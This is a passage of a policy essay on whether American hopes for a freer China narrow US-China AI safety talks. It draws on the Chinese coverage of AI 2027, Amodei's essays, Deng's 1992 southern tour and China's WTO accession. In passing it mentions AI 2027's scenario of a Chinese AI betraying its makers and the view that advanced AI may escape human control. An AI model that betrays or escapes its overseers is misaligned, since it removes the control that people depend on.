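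Kokotajlo made a related point about Plan A to Axios for its *First look*. He thought the right course was worth recommending even to people who would probably ignore the advice. That is a sound rule for a writer, but a negotiator needs the audience to agree.

A weightier reason to be frank about repression is that AI may strengthen autocracy. Amodei argues that dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and that people sometimes refuse. AI could remove that limit. If he is right, an agreement that makes both governments feel secure might also help to make Party rule permanent. Its supporters would owe some explanation to the Chinese public, who, as he notes, "have no voice in the actions of their government." This reason applies even if frankness wins no votes, and it does not require anyone to claim that safety talks will end repression.

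Finally, Beijing already assumes the worst. Chen Yixin's warning that hostile forces never relax did not depend on anything an AI company had said, and other Americans supply more explicit material. In July 2025 the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, published *China after Communism*, a report on preparing for a China without the Party. Such reports would exist even if one AI laboratory stayed silent. This argument is strongest for writers who have no part in the talks and weaker for a participating government or company, because a Chinese opponent of the talks could quote its own words against it.

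### How Chinese websites covered *AI 2027*

Researchers who searched Chinese-language news sites, forums, video platforms and blogs found little sign that the coup in *AI 2027* had caused a stir in China, as it should have if Beijing hears everything. They analysed nine items, mostly from 4–7 April 2025. Readers in China could open the original site without software to get round the censors, even though it described the Party's overthrow.

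More than half of the nine items cut the China material or reduced it to a line or two. The most prominent was an article by the technology outlet New Intelligence Era, which also ran on Sina Finance and The Paper, two large news platforms. Its timeline of the scenario left out every entry about China. One video maker kept most of the Chinese plot but left out the 2030 protests. Liu Wei, a blogger who may not live in China, included the Chinese AI's betrayal, using a nickname for China, but left out the slowdown ending.

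One of the frankest accounts, which kept the stolen models and Taiwan, described the scenario as science fiction and had 24 views two weeks later. The large exception was a discussion on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, which had about 155,000 views. Many commenters there objected to what they saw as the authors' bias against China.

Since the original was freely available, writers and editors most likely removed what they thought could get them into trouble. But editorial rules or a direct order could have produced the same cuts, and the researchers could not tell which explanation was right. Several of the nine items also wrongly gave the report's length as 76 pages instead of 71, so their writers probably copied from one another rather than each deciding separately what to cut.

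None of this shows much about how the leadership reacted to the scenario. Censors tend to focus on material that could mobilize many people, and a long English document with few Chinese readers may not have been worth blocking. Senior officials also don't rely on Sina Finance to learn what Americans write about overthrowing them. The coverage would have looked the same whether they had read the scenario closely, dismissed it or never heard of it.

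## The case that such hopes make Beijing narrow the talks

Beijing may react to what Americans say even if it already assumes the worst about their intentions. Chinese leaders decide how much contact to allow, officials argue for and against it, security staff approve the delegates, and negotiators judge each request. A stated hope could affect the talks through any of these groups, and the evidence of its effect would differ for each.

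### Leaders' suspicions

A Chinese leader who is unsure whether an American safety proposal is really about safety is likelier to doubt it after reading that its sponsor also wants the Party gone. If this reaction is common, we would expect Beijing to respond more coldly to safety proposals that come with political remarks than to similar proposals without them, and to focus on those remarks in its replies.

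In June and July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies said that safety might require slowing AI development. Matt Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found some coverage of these statements in the Chinese media but no official statement. On 12 September, Amodei made a similar call in an essay that also warned about the Party. He asked Washington to tighten chip export controls and crack down on "distillation" (training a model on another model's output). Within days, the foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering" and *Global Times* called it a "Cold War script." Sheehan and Zhuang write that when a proposal comes with an attack on the Party, the Party "will invariably focus on the attack."

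But the official complaint was about containment. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry saw the plan as a bid for "technological hegemony." None of the replies described in these sources accused Amodei of wanting to change China's political system.

He had come much closer to that in January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he backed Chinese dissidents and wanted to weaken autocracies from inside. Chinese writers treated that essay gently. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) examines 61 Chinese sources on it and three other Western essays, and classes 85% of them as neutral. One popular WeChat account called Amodei "gentle and elegant." The study found no coherent state-led narrative about such writing. If hopes for political change offended leaders most, the January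 essay should have drawn the harsher reply. Timing may explain part of the difference, since by September people in Washington were debating the slowdown.

Some of the suspicion also seems not to depend on what Americans say. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a *Global Times* report, quotes Chinese experts who thought that Americans for and against an AI slowdown were both trying to contain China. Experts who see containment in both positions would probably be suspicious even if no American voiced hope for political change in China.

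### Opponents and supporters inside the system

Even if China's leaders have made up their minds, the officials under them may disagree about the talks. When someone on the foreign side states a hope for political change in China, opponents can quote it, and supporters have to explain why they want to work with that person. Outsiders rarely see these arguments, but they might see supporters protect themselves by passing on a foreigner's technical remarks without the political ones, or by saying in advance that cooperation implies nothing about values.

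Chinese coverage of the four essays fits this. Competition between the United States and China was a central theme of all four, but only 43% of the sources mentioned it. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's January essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the Party as a threat. Like the researchers who studied the coverage of *AI 2027*, AI Frontiers suspects self-censorship, but adds that some editors may simply have thought their readers preferred technology to geopolitics. Someone who wanted Chinese engineers to worry about losing control of AI would have had good reason to make the same cut. The omission offers only limited protection, because an opponent can look up the missing paragraph.

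Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, advocates talks and takes some care over values. Xiao (2026), in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, wrote in March that limited cooperation on AI "would not presuppose value convergence or institutional integration." In September Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, asked for venues where experts could disagree without "unintended political, regulatory, or reputational consequences" for themselves or their employers. Eleven days later *Global Times* quoted Xiao in its report attacking Amodei's essay. Xiao's mild comment was that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

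An advocate under pressure might behave like this, but so might one who believed the remark about Anthropic, which is true. Xiao also worried that researchers who attend such meetings might find it harder to travel later. That could refer to American visas as easily as to Chinese exit permission.

### Who attends

If a stated hope marks an exchange as politically risky, Chinese security organs have a reason to vet the participants more strictly. They might prefer diplomats, who know how to keep to instructions, to engineers, who might say something unplanned. The talks could then lose the people able to answer technical questions even though the agenda stayed the same. If so, Chinese delegations should become less technical after a political statement, while engineers should keep attending comparable meetings whose foreign hosts had made no such statement.

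Export controls may explain Beijing's approach to the official talks in Geneva in May 2024 more simply than fear of peaceful evolution does. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recall that Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, and that the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Singer's explanation, in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), is that the Chinese side wanted Washington to lift its export controls. That goal would also explain why Beijing sent diplomats.

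Both governments also have what Xiao calls an "expertise-authority gap": much of the knowledge about advanced AI is in companies, universities and specialist groups, while governments have the authority to act on it. A foreign ministry that fills a delegation from its own staff will send diplomats regardless of what anyone in Washington says about democracy. Without a record of who was considered and turned down, we can learn little from a list of delegates about whether fear of peaceful evolution influenced the choice.

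### Concessions as precedents

Suppose Beijing considers telling Washington about serious AI accidents, a small concession on its own. If the American sponsors have said they hope openness will spread, a Chinese negotiator has to consider what they might request next, perhaps published accident reports, then outside inspectors, then protection for employees who complain. Refusing the harmless first step starts to look prudent. In support, the negotiator could cite the instruction in the government's 2025 white paper to stop non-political risks from growing into political ones.

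If fear of peaceful evolution were narrowing the talks, Chinese negotiators would accept single exchanges but resist standing bodies, and would ask for wording that ruled out any precedent. The strongest evidence would be a refusal of measures that create a habit of disclosure without revealing secrets, because ordinary secrecy explains many other refusals. For example, any government would hesitate to let inspectors check the chips in a data centre. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that such inspectors could also learn about the centre's hardware and security systems.

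Americans do sometimes say publicly where a first step should lead. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, proposes that the talks begin with sharing information, with no expectation of agreement. The article presents this as a first step towards a system in which Chinese open models would have to pass American safety certification before American platforms could host them. A Chinese negotiator who read it would have good reason to be cautious about sharing information. But the precedent to fear in this case is commercial, so while fear of precedents seems plausible, a hope for liberalization is only one possible cause of it.

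### An agenda without values

People who accept this case recommend that the two governments discuss dangers they both fear and leave values off the agenda. They also say American sponsors should not promise anyone, including Congress, that the talks will change China.

*Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) gave an early defence of agreement without shared values. It combined the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement," in which people who disagree about fundamentals still agree on a particular case, with John Rawls's "overlapping consensus," in which groups support the same rule for different reasons. Washington and Beijing could use the same test of whether AI models help with biological weapons, though Washington might want it because it owes its citizens protection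 and Beijing because an epidemic would threaten social order.

Critics of this approach worry that rules without shared foundations will be empty or will fail under pressure. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues reply that a rule with several independent justifications is more robust than a rule with one. They exclude cases in which one culture uses practical arguments to force its values on another, which is what a suspicious Party official thinks safety talks are for. They suggest threats to safety may be an easier place to start, but also recommend researcher exchanges and shared visions of a good future with AI. An official who dislikes the contact itself would object to the exchanges even if nobody mentioned values.

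*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 44 American and Chinese government and company documents collected in April 2024. It found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong overlap on concerns about unreliable systems and about how little users are told. But similar wording can hide different aims. Jay Kimmel notes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that "secure and controllable" AI can mean protecting users or protecting a country's own technology industry from foreigners.

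A topic can also matter to both sides and still be too dangerous to work on together. Bucknall and colleagues asked whether joint work in four areas would speed up dangerous AI generally, help the rival catch up, expose secrets or give someone a chance to do damage. They judged work on ways to verify claims about AI systems, and on shared protocols such as a common definition of an AI incident, less risky than joint infrastructure or joint evaluations of models. They cite an early-1960s precedent in which Washington gave Moscow basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorized detonation of nuclear weapons. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons.

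Diplomats and policy writers often still want to start with evaluations, because these address the worst dangers. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked seven former US officials and six participants in unofficial talks or AI safety work to rate twelve topics for feasibility and value. The highest-rated topics overall were chemical, biological and nuclear threats; biosecurity controls on models; misuse by non-state actors; and nuclear risk. The former officials were more pessimistic, and gave only two topics a better than even chance of productive talks: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The sample is tiny and comes largely from Kimmel's own contacts, but people who have sat through failed dialogues with China probably have some sense of what is feasible.

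Singer suggests that the two sides could discuss evaluations without revealing too much by comparing how they organize "red teams," which try to make a model misbehave, while withholding their prompts and any specialist biology. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, would accept some leakage. He would probably want even an adversary to have a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable.

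MacCarthy and Schonander propose the most restrictive version of the policy. Government experts would share methods for dealing with a short list of technical risks, but they would not bargain. The talks would exclude export controls, Chinese access to American models and pressure on China's open-source strategy. Like Sheehan and Singer, MacCarthy and Schonander don't base the case for narrow talks on Beijing's fear of peaceful evolution. All four think each government will act only in its own interest, and they don't want Washington to trade chips for promises. Their position complicates the claim that Beijing narrows the talks, because its delegates in Geneva wanted to add a subject that these Americans would exclude.

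Xiao's agenda for the talks is wider, covering misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and effects on society such as harm to children and lost jobs. Xiao proposes emergency contact points, a regular technical working group and voluntary lists of unacceptable cyber activities. Both governments would also avoid new sanctions just before a meeting and tone down talk of rivalry. Xiao says Beijing has always wanted technical engagement "rather than politicized discussions," but concedes that it has not published a clear agenda.

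Parts of this list involve values more than they appear to. Xiao includes coordinated responses to AI-generated disinformation, but the two governments would first have to agree on what counts as disinformation. Kimmel expects that they will never agree on censorship. An agenda that kept values out would have to drop the disinformation item, though a Chinese official might regard it as routine security work.

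### If the talks never spread

The obvious objection to staying quiet about liberalization so that the talks survive is that it defeats the policy's purpose, since the talks may then never touch politics. Haas would have expected that anyway between governments with such different elites. Xiao writes that Western governments tend to see trust as something that rules and transparency can build, while Chinese diplomats more often see it as a precondition for cooperation. If so, years of successful technical meetings may not produce the trust needed to widen the talks.

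The best reply is that reducing the risk is reason enough for talks. Shared testing methods that stop one engineered epidemic are worth having, whoever governs China. Sheehan argues for "AI safety in parallel," in which each country makes its own systems safer for its own reasons and treats any binding agreement as a bonus. He says talks would still help, even if both sides would act anyway, by giving them better methods and some knowledge of what the other is doing. Without that knowledge, leaders in each capital will assume that the other is racing recklessly. He admits that the approach may prove insufficient.

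Supporters of narrow talks still hope the talks will grow modestly. MacCarthy and Schonander think the meetings could become a wider network of regulators, and Xiao expects emergency contacts to develop into a system for managing crises. Both would still be cooperation on AI risk. A sponsor whose real aim is a freer China has to give up that aim as a purpose of the talks, not just stop mentioning it.

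That is a lot to ask of someone who fears, as Amodei does, that AI could make autocracy permanent. How much they would concede depends partly on the topic. Joint work on tracing AI-generated content, which Xiao also proposes, could help a censor more than comparing tests for dangerous biology, which helps very little.

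## The case that interests decide, tested on China's trade opening

Leaving values off the agenda is worthwhile only if American statements about values change what Beijing does. A rival view holds that they mostly don't. On this view, Chinese leaders already assume that Washington would like the Party gone, so they learn very little from hearing it again. They judge an offer by what it will bring them and whether they can contain the risks. It therefore makes little difference whether an American sponsor publicly hopes for a freer China, and anyone who wants broader talks would do better to offer Beijing more.

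The view that interests decide is compatible with everything Party leaders have said about peaceful evolution. It conflicts only with the claim that their fear determines how much they cooperate. The view is strongest if the leaders meant what they said, because people who are already sure of a threat are the hardest to alarm further.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up, and only their relative sizes matter. Suppose Chinese leaders are choosing between broad and narrow talks on AI, and they put the chance that the Americans are using the talks as a cover for subversion at 0.95. Broad talks would bring China's leaders a gain of 14, but also a loss of 10 if the talks are a cover. Narrow talks would bring them a gain of 4, but also a loss of 1 if the talks are a cover.

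Broad talks are then worth 14 − 0.95 × 10 = 4.5 to them, and narrow talks are worth 4 − 0.95 × 1 = 3.05. So they choose broad talks even though they are nearly certain the other side means them harm.

Suppose the American sponsor now tells a newspaper that the talks will help liberalize China, and that a subverter is twice as likely to say this as a sincere partner. The odds of subversion double from 19 to 1 to 38 to 1, which raises the leaders' belief in subversion from 0.95 to 0.974. The value of broad talks falls to 4.26 and that of narrow talks to 3.03, so the leaders still prefer broad talks. With these figures, no statement could reverse the choice, because even leaders certain of subversion would value broad talks at 4 and narrow talks at 3.

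The result changes if opponents inside the Chinese system can use the statement against officials who favour broad talks. If that adds a domestic penalty of 2, the value of broad talks drops to 2.26, below that of narrow talks. But if broad talks offered a gain of 30 instead of 14, they would again be worth more than narrow talks, by a wide margin.

| | Belief in subversion | Broad talks | Narrow talks |
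|---|---|---|---|
| Before the statement | 0.95 | 4.50 | 3.05 |
| After the statement | 0.974 | 4.26 | 3.03 |
| With a domestic cost of 2 as well | 0.974 | 2.26 | 3.03 |
| With that cost and a broad gain of 30 | 0.974 | 18.26 | 3.03 |

Both views are compatible with a Beijing that is suspicious and weighs benefits against drawbacks. They differ on how much Beijing expects to gain and how large a penalty supporters of talks would face at home. Neither quantity is easy to observe, and small differences matter near the tipping point. With the domestic penalty at 2, raising the broad gain from 14 to 15 would bring broad talks back.

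Choosing 0.95 also favours the view that words don't matter, because a belief that high has little room to rise. Leaders who started at 0.5 would move to 0.67 on hearing the same statement, and broad talks would lose about seven times as much value as in the table. But the statement may be weaker evidence than the example assumes. An American president who needs votes in Congress might promise a freer China whether or not he cared about it, and a Chinese leader who understood this would hardly adjust that belief.

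### The campaign against peaceful evolution, 1989–1992

China's dispute over foreign business after Tiananmen is a useful test because everyone involved had just watched communist governments fall across eastern Europe. In November 1989 the Central Committee passed a resolution stating that reform had gone too fast. According to the encyclopedia article *Deng Xiaoping's southern tour*, market reform then virtually halted while the Party concentrated on preventing peaceful evolution.

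The campaign gave opponents of the market a powerful argument. These opponents, known in Chinese politics as the "left", were orthodox Marxists who wanted to keep the economy under central planning. They could say that each foreign factory brought more capitalism into China and that the West wanted this, which turned a dispute over investment rules into one about loyalty.

Conservatives had also taken over the propaganda apparatus after the crackdown. When Shanghai's main paper published articles praising Deng Xiaoping's ideas in 1991, leftist writers attacked the articles in the national press, according to MacFarquhar's *Deng's Last Campaign*. Chen Yun's follower Deng Liqun (no relation) kept writing too. *Socialism or Capitalism*, another encyclopedia article, dates his three pseudonymous essays against peaceful evolution to 5 January 1992.

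Less than two weeks later Deng Xiaoping, then 87 and without any formal post, set off for the south. He spent a month in Wuchang, Shanghai and two of the special economic zones, where China offered foreign investors easier terms. In *Excerpts from Talks Given in Wuchang, Shenzhen, Zhuhai and Shanghai* (Deng, 1992), he complained of theorists and politicians who tried to intimidate people by "pinning political labels on them." He called the belief that peaceful evolution would come chiefly through the economy a leftist error, and told the Party to guard against the left more than the right.

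He said that foreign-invested firms made up only a quarter of the economy in Shenzhen, the zone next to Hong Kong, and that they provided tax revenue, wages for Chinese workers and lessons for Chinese managers. People who thought that more foreign firms meant more capitalism "lack basic knowledge," he said. The state still had its large enterprises and, "more important, political power is in our hands." He also claimed that the Party had survived 1989 because reform had raised living standards.

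He still believed in the threat. In the same talks he said that "imperialists" were pushing China towards peaceful evolution and were placing their hopes in later generations of leaders. He had once said that the struggle against bourgeois liberalization would take twenty years, and now thought it would take longer. But he expected any trouble to start inside the Party, and the remedies he proposed were to promote reliable successors, educate the army and the young, and suppress liberal ideas early. He feared peaceful evolution as much as anyone and still asked for more foreign-owned factories, much as the interests view would predict.

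Deng needed some effort to get his way. Local papers and the Communist-run press in Hong Kong reported his praise for the special economic zones, but officials took a month to put his remarks into an internal document, and another month passed before *People's Daily* and national television publicized the trip. Other leaders then supported him. At its annual session, the legislature had Premier Li Peng's report revised because it showed too little enthusiasm for reform. Tian Jiyun, a vice-premier, mocked leftists in a speech at the Central Party School by suggesting that they get their own zone, with no foreigners and plenty of queues, and a videotape of the speech became a bestseller. In the first half of 1992, foreign investors committed $14.6 billion, more than four times as much as a year earlier.

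The tour stopped the campaign from holding back the economy but did not change the political doctrine. Reformist intellectuals who took Deng's attack on the left as an invitation to speak up published a book of essays that spring, and the propaganda department suppressed it. In July a court sentenced Bao Tong, chief aide to the ousted general secretary Zhao Ziyang, to seven years in prison after a trial of less than six hours. MacFarquhar reports that Bao might have avoided a trial if Deng's office had not demanded his punishment.

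The episode also partly supports the other side. The charge of aiding peaceful evolution was serious enough that the most powerful man in China had to leave the capital to fight it, and he needed two months to get his answer into the Party's own newspaper. A deputy minister who wanted AI talks could not fight the charge that way. But the leftists of 1991 hardly needed a new American statement to quote, because they could point to the collapse of communist rule in eastern Europe and, later that year, the collapse of the Soviet Union.

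### Joining the WTO

China's entry into the World Trade Organization is a harder test of the view that stated hopes for political change in China deter Beijing. American leaders said publicly and often that membership would change China politically, and Beijing joined anyway.

Beijing had turned down an easier offer in the 1970s. According to *The road to the WTO*, a chapter in Hui Feng's history of the accession, the head of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's forerunner, invited China to join after Taiwan lost its observer seat. Maoist radicals regarded GATT as a hostile capitalist club, and Beijing refused. In 1986 Beijing applied on its own initiative. By then both the leaders and their interests had changed, so the reversal cannot show which change mattered more.

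The talks took fifteen years. They seemed close to success when Western governments broke them off after Tiananmen, and they resumed in late 1991. Deng's tour helped because the Party congress that followed it declared a market economy to be the goal, which foreign negotiators found easier to understand than China's earlier descriptions of its system. A bid to finish by the end of 1994 failed because Washington had raised its demands and Chinese ministries and industries, backed by conservative Party officials, resisted the terms. A *People's Daily* editorial then accused Western countries of "having ulterior motives". But if those countries had hoped to subvert China through trade, it would have been odd for them to keep it out.

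Beijing and Washington reached agreement in November 1999. Congress then had to decide whether to give China permanent normal trade relations, which would end an annual vote on whether Chinese goods could enter at ordinary tariff rates. President Bill Clinton argued for the change in a speech at Johns Hopkins University in Washington on 8 March 2000. CFR Education's *Primary Sources from Post-Cold War Engagement with China* calls the speech the clearest statement of his theory that economic integration would bring political change.

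Clinton said that WTO membership was likely to have "a profound impact on human rights and political liberty." He also said it would speed the decline of state-owned industry, which had been "a big source of the Communist Party's power." Both remarks appear in CCCME's *Chinese politics and the WTO* (2013), an article written for the tenth anniversary of China's entry and reposted by a Chinese chamber of commerce. A Party theorist could readily cite them as an admission that Americans used trade to weaken the Party.

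Other officials were just as frank. Six days earlier Charlene Barshefsky, the US trade representative, said in *U.S. Trade Policy and the Trading System* (2000) that the opening would weaken hardliners' ability to isolate the Chinese public "from outside influences and ideas." Her successor, Robert Zoellick, told the ministerial meeting that approved China's entry in November 2001 that membership would promote "political and economic reform" (*USTR Zoellick on China Accession to WTO*). China became a member the following month.

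Chinese leaders evidently took such remarks seriously. In April 2002, four months after China joined the WTO, Premier Zhu Rongji warned provincial officials that Western hostile forces were still pursuing "their strategy of Westernising and breaking up our country." Many in the West saw Zhu as China's great economic reformer, and he had done as much as anyone to get China into the WTO. CCCME notes that the speech was published only years later, in a four-volume edition of his speeches.

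Zhu had a motive to blame foreigners, though. He cited large protests by state-enterprise workers early that year as a sign of "infiltration and sabotage," while independent observers found little trace of foreign involvement. The restructuring he favoured had cut jobs in state enterprises from 112 million in 1996 to 86 million in 2000, which is enough to explain the workers' anger. His warning shows that a leader who welcomed WTO entry could still tell his own officials that the West was subversive, but it doesn't show whether he was worried himself.

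President Jiang Zemin had addressed the leadership's seminar on the WTO two months before, on 25 February. According to the state television report, CCTV's *President Jiang on Work After China's Entry into WTO* (2002), he called entry a historic step and asked officials to make Chinese firms more competitive and to safeguard the country's security and fundamental interests. The report mentions no American plan to change China's political system. Leaders who had decided that the agreement benefited China had little reason to publicize American motives.

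### What the agreement was worth to Beijing

The expected gains from WTO membership were large. Joseph Fewsmith's *The Political and Social Implications of China's Accession to the WTO* (2001) records that China's foreign trade had grown from about $20 billion in 1978 to $474 billion in 2000. Permanent normal trade relations would guarantee access to the American market. Economists expected membership to add 1.5 per cent to China's annual growth rate once its commitments were in force, and Chinese economists predicted $1 trillion of foreign investment by 2005. The investment forecast looks wildly optimistic, given that China had taken in some $290 billion over the previous five years, but China's leaders had to decide using the forecasts available at the time.

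Zhu also wanted the agreement because foreign competition would force changes that he could not easily order. Ministries that had grown up with the planned economy were blocking his attempts to restructure it. Fewsmith thought that Beijing's new vigour in the negotiations was connected to the debts of state enterprises, which threatened the whole financial system. So Zhu to some extent wanted the smaller state sector that Clinton promised Americans, though the two disagreed about what would happen to the Party afterwards.

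Pursuing a trade deal hurt China's leaders at home. In April 1999 Washington rejected an unusually generous Chinese offer, and in May American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. *China and the WTO* (Fewsmith 1999) describes how nationalist opponents then attacked Jiang for "selling out the country," while Zhu took most of the public criticism. The two governments still had a deal by November. In Fewsmith's account, the anger was about concessions and softness towards the United States, and had little to do with American hopes for democracy. Compared with the invented example, the domestic damage was real but came from a different source, and the gain was large enough to outweigh it.

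Few Chinese openly accused America of plotting to use the WTO to "Westernise" China, though Clinton had made the accusation easy to make. Han Deqiang, a Beijing academic, warned of such a plot in a book. CCCME calls him a rare exception and attributes the lack of public criticism to the prestige of membership, though critics may also have kept quiet because the leadership had already decided to join.

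Clinton's speech is limited evidence because he gave it nearly four months after the two governments had settled their terms. He opened *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies* (Clinton, 2000) by thanking the negotiators who had "wrung the last drop of blood out of" the agreement. His promises could not have made Beijing offer less in those bilateral talks. They could only have made it walk away or take a harder line in the remaining WTO negotiations, which ran until September 2001. Beijing did not walk away, but we can't tell from the outcome whether it conceded a little less on some tariff or licence because of what Clinton and Barshefsky had said.

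Beijing could also discount the speech as salesmanship. Clinton was trying to win a bitterly contested vote that Beijing also wanted him to win. Chinese officials who understood Congress may even have been glad that he made the argument, whatever they thought of its content. An AI company that publishes a hope for the end of one-party rule is not helping Beijing win a vote.

### What Beijing accepted and what it kept out

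Chinese officials agreed to more openness than one might expect from a suspicious government. During the GATT talks, foreign negotiators asked them more than 1,000 questions about planning, prices and the secrecy of Chinese policy. The trade ministry published 31 previously internal documents in response. The final terms went further. As Zoellick told American businesspeople in January 2002, China would have to repeal or revise thousands of laws and regulations, let the public comment on new drafts (which had already begun), and have courts review complaints against arbitrary official acts (*USTR Outlines Implications of WTO Accession for China, Taiwan*).

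A Chinese negotiator worried about precedents ought to resist obligations like these, under which officials explain themselves, outsiders comment, and judges may overrule a bureau. Zoellick presented them as steps towards political change. He said freer markets did "not guarantee a smooth transition to a just and democratic society," but made one possible. Beijing still accepted the obligations, which is strong evidence against the idea that it rejects any concession to which Americans attach a political hope.

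But the obligations applied to trade and the agencies that regulate it. None of the terms Zoellick listed concerned elections, the Party's control of appointments or the rights of dissidents. The WTO negotiations were large but still narrow, in the sense used for AI talks, because they did not cover political values. Beijing accepted a huge technical agreement with people who openly hoped for political change, but the negotiations don't show that it agreed to discuss such change.

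The Party still guarded its power in the years around the agreement. In the 1980s reformers had wanted to separate government from business, which promised growth, and the Party from government, which would have limited the Party's power. Fewsmith writes that after Tiananmen the leadership dropped the second reform as too dangerous to stability but made the first a central aim of major Party meetings in 1993 and 1997.

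It also protected parts of the economy. The foreign trade law of 1994 opened trade in goods and technology but kept services such as banking and transport sheltered. Insurance, farm import quotas and the distribution of audio-visual products were among the last points settled in 2001. Film and music carry ideas, so the Party had an obvious political reason to hold out on audio-visual distribution. But insurance was the most difficult of the three, and it posed no ideological threat. Ordinary protection of Chinese firms explains much of the list.

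The Party paid more attention to ideology as trade opened. It issued a document on strengthening ideological and political work in September 1999, two months before the deal with Washington. Jiang spoke at a national conference on the subject nine months after the document (Jiang 2000, *Speech at the Ideological and Political Work Conference*). The dates rule out Clinton's speech as the original cause, but they show that the leaders saw no contradiction between importing more from America and tightening political instruction at home. Jiang also pushed to admit private business owners to the Party, bringing in a group that might otherwise have become independent of it. In later years officials worked harder to set up Party cells in private firms.

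The defences included an 86-kilometre fence that the authorities had built between Shenzhen and the rest of China. It was meant to contain the crime and corruption that conservatives associated with the zone, while still allowing foreign factories there.

Measures like these reduce the loss in the invented example instead of raising the gain. If Party cells, censors and fences cut the loss from 10 to 5, broad talks would be worth 7.13 even after the domestic cost of 2, more than twice the value of narrow ones. Deng made the same point when he said that political power was "in our hands", since he thought the West meant harm but would fail.

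### Why AI talks are a smaller prize

AI safety talks offer nothing like the gains of WTO entry. An agreement to report AI accidents would not open a market or raise wages in Guangdong. Its main benefit would be preventing disasters, and each government can get some of that benefit by making its own systems safer, as Sheehan's plan for "AI safety in parallel" assumes. Deng could take doubters to Shenzhen and show them the buildings, but a Chinese official who favours sharing test methods has no comparable results to show, and few exporters or provincial governors will lobby for it.

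People who expect advanced AI to escape human control would say that the gain from AI safety talks is far larger than the gain from any trade agreement. If they are right, Beijing has more at stake than it did in 2001. But the prediction depends on what Chinese leaders expect. They had seen two decades of growth when they judged the value of joining the WTO, but they have no comparable experience of an AI catastrophe.

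China has less to gain from AI safety talks than it did from trade, so a domestic downside that the gains from trade would easily outweigh might be enough to keep the talks narrow. China's trade opening therefore gives Americans little reason to think they can promise a freer China and negotiate over AI at the same time. Access to advanced American chips would be a gain more like those from trade, and Chinese companies would be ready to argue for it. If interests decide, Beijing would tolerate a good deal of American talk about freedom to get the chips, but the leading proposals for narrow safety talks leave them out.

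## What Beijing did with foreign programmes that had political aims

Beijing valued WTO membership so highly that American talk of political change was unlikely to deter it from joining. English teachers, visiting professors and foreign charities offered China far less. If stated political aims make Beijing less willing to cooperate, the effect should be easier to see in how it treated these groups.

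Chinese authorities treated political programmes worse than technical ones. But groups with political aims usually also do political work, such as paying lawyers for people harmed by officials, and Beijing may object to that work regardless of how they describe it.

### Fulbright and the Peace Corps after Tiananmen

Chinese propaganda had called the Peace Corps, an American government agency that sends volunteers abroad, a tool of imperialism and a front for the CIA since its founding in 1961. When American diplomats raised the idea of a China programme around 1980, a senior Foreign Ministry official told them that the name would have to change, according to The China Project's *The inside story of the Peace Corps in China* (2021). An American who worked on educational exchanges suggested a separate Chinese name, perhaps "Modernization Corps" after Deng Xiaoping's Four Modernizations, and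 recalled that "the Chinese loved it!" The two governments eventually settled on "U.S.-China Friendship Volunteers."

Jon Keeton, who led the American negotiators in 1988, had trouble explaining the volunteers' purpose to Chinese officials until he mentioned the old "friends of China," many of them children of missionaries. He said these friends were dying and asked who would replace them. He was in effect telling the officials that the programme would change Americans, and they began to show interest. The first volunteers were to teach English in Sichuan.

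By May 1989 the Peace Corps had an inoffensive name in China and a purpose that Chinese officials liked. The first 23 volunteers for China had finished a week of classes in Washington when the army attacked the protesters in Beijing. On 23 June the Peace Corps learned that Beijing had postponed the programme.

Some Americans did see the volunteers as a way to change China. James Lilley, the US ambassador, wanted to delay their arrival as a punishment, but the State Department preferred to keep this "powerful tool to bring change in China" in reserve. The phrase comes from an internal memo, so Chinese officials probably never saw it. But they could have seen Senator Patrick Leahy's public remark, two days after the crackdown, that the Peace Corps might now matter more to China than it had a few months earlier.

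Beijing's treatment of the Fulbright programme, which pays for American and foreign scholars to teach and study in each other's countries, suggests a simpler motive. That August the Chronicle of Higher Education's *China Is Reported About to Postpone All Fulbright Exchanges for a Year* (1989) described the postponement as a protest against American sanctions and Washington's sheltering of dissidents.

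Ideology seems to have played some part too. A Washington Post report from April 1990, which the Roanoke Times ran as *China Agrees to Fulbright Exchanges*, mentions objections from orthodox Marxist officials. Some apparently thought that Fulbright's emphasis on the humanities was opposed to communism. Others didn't want Peace Corps volunteers meeting ordinary Chinese in the provinces. This was an objection to contact itself, like the one that officers later made in *Silent Contest*.

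But officials who feared the humanities did not get their way in the deal that restored Fulbright that month. Beijing cut the exchange from 23 scholars a year in each direction to 16 but kept some of the most political subjects. Americans would still teach subjects such as law, literature and history, and Chinese scholars would still do research on the United States. Technical cooperation fared better. On the day the report appeared, China was due to launch an American-made communications satellite on a Chinese rocket, though that was also a commercial job.

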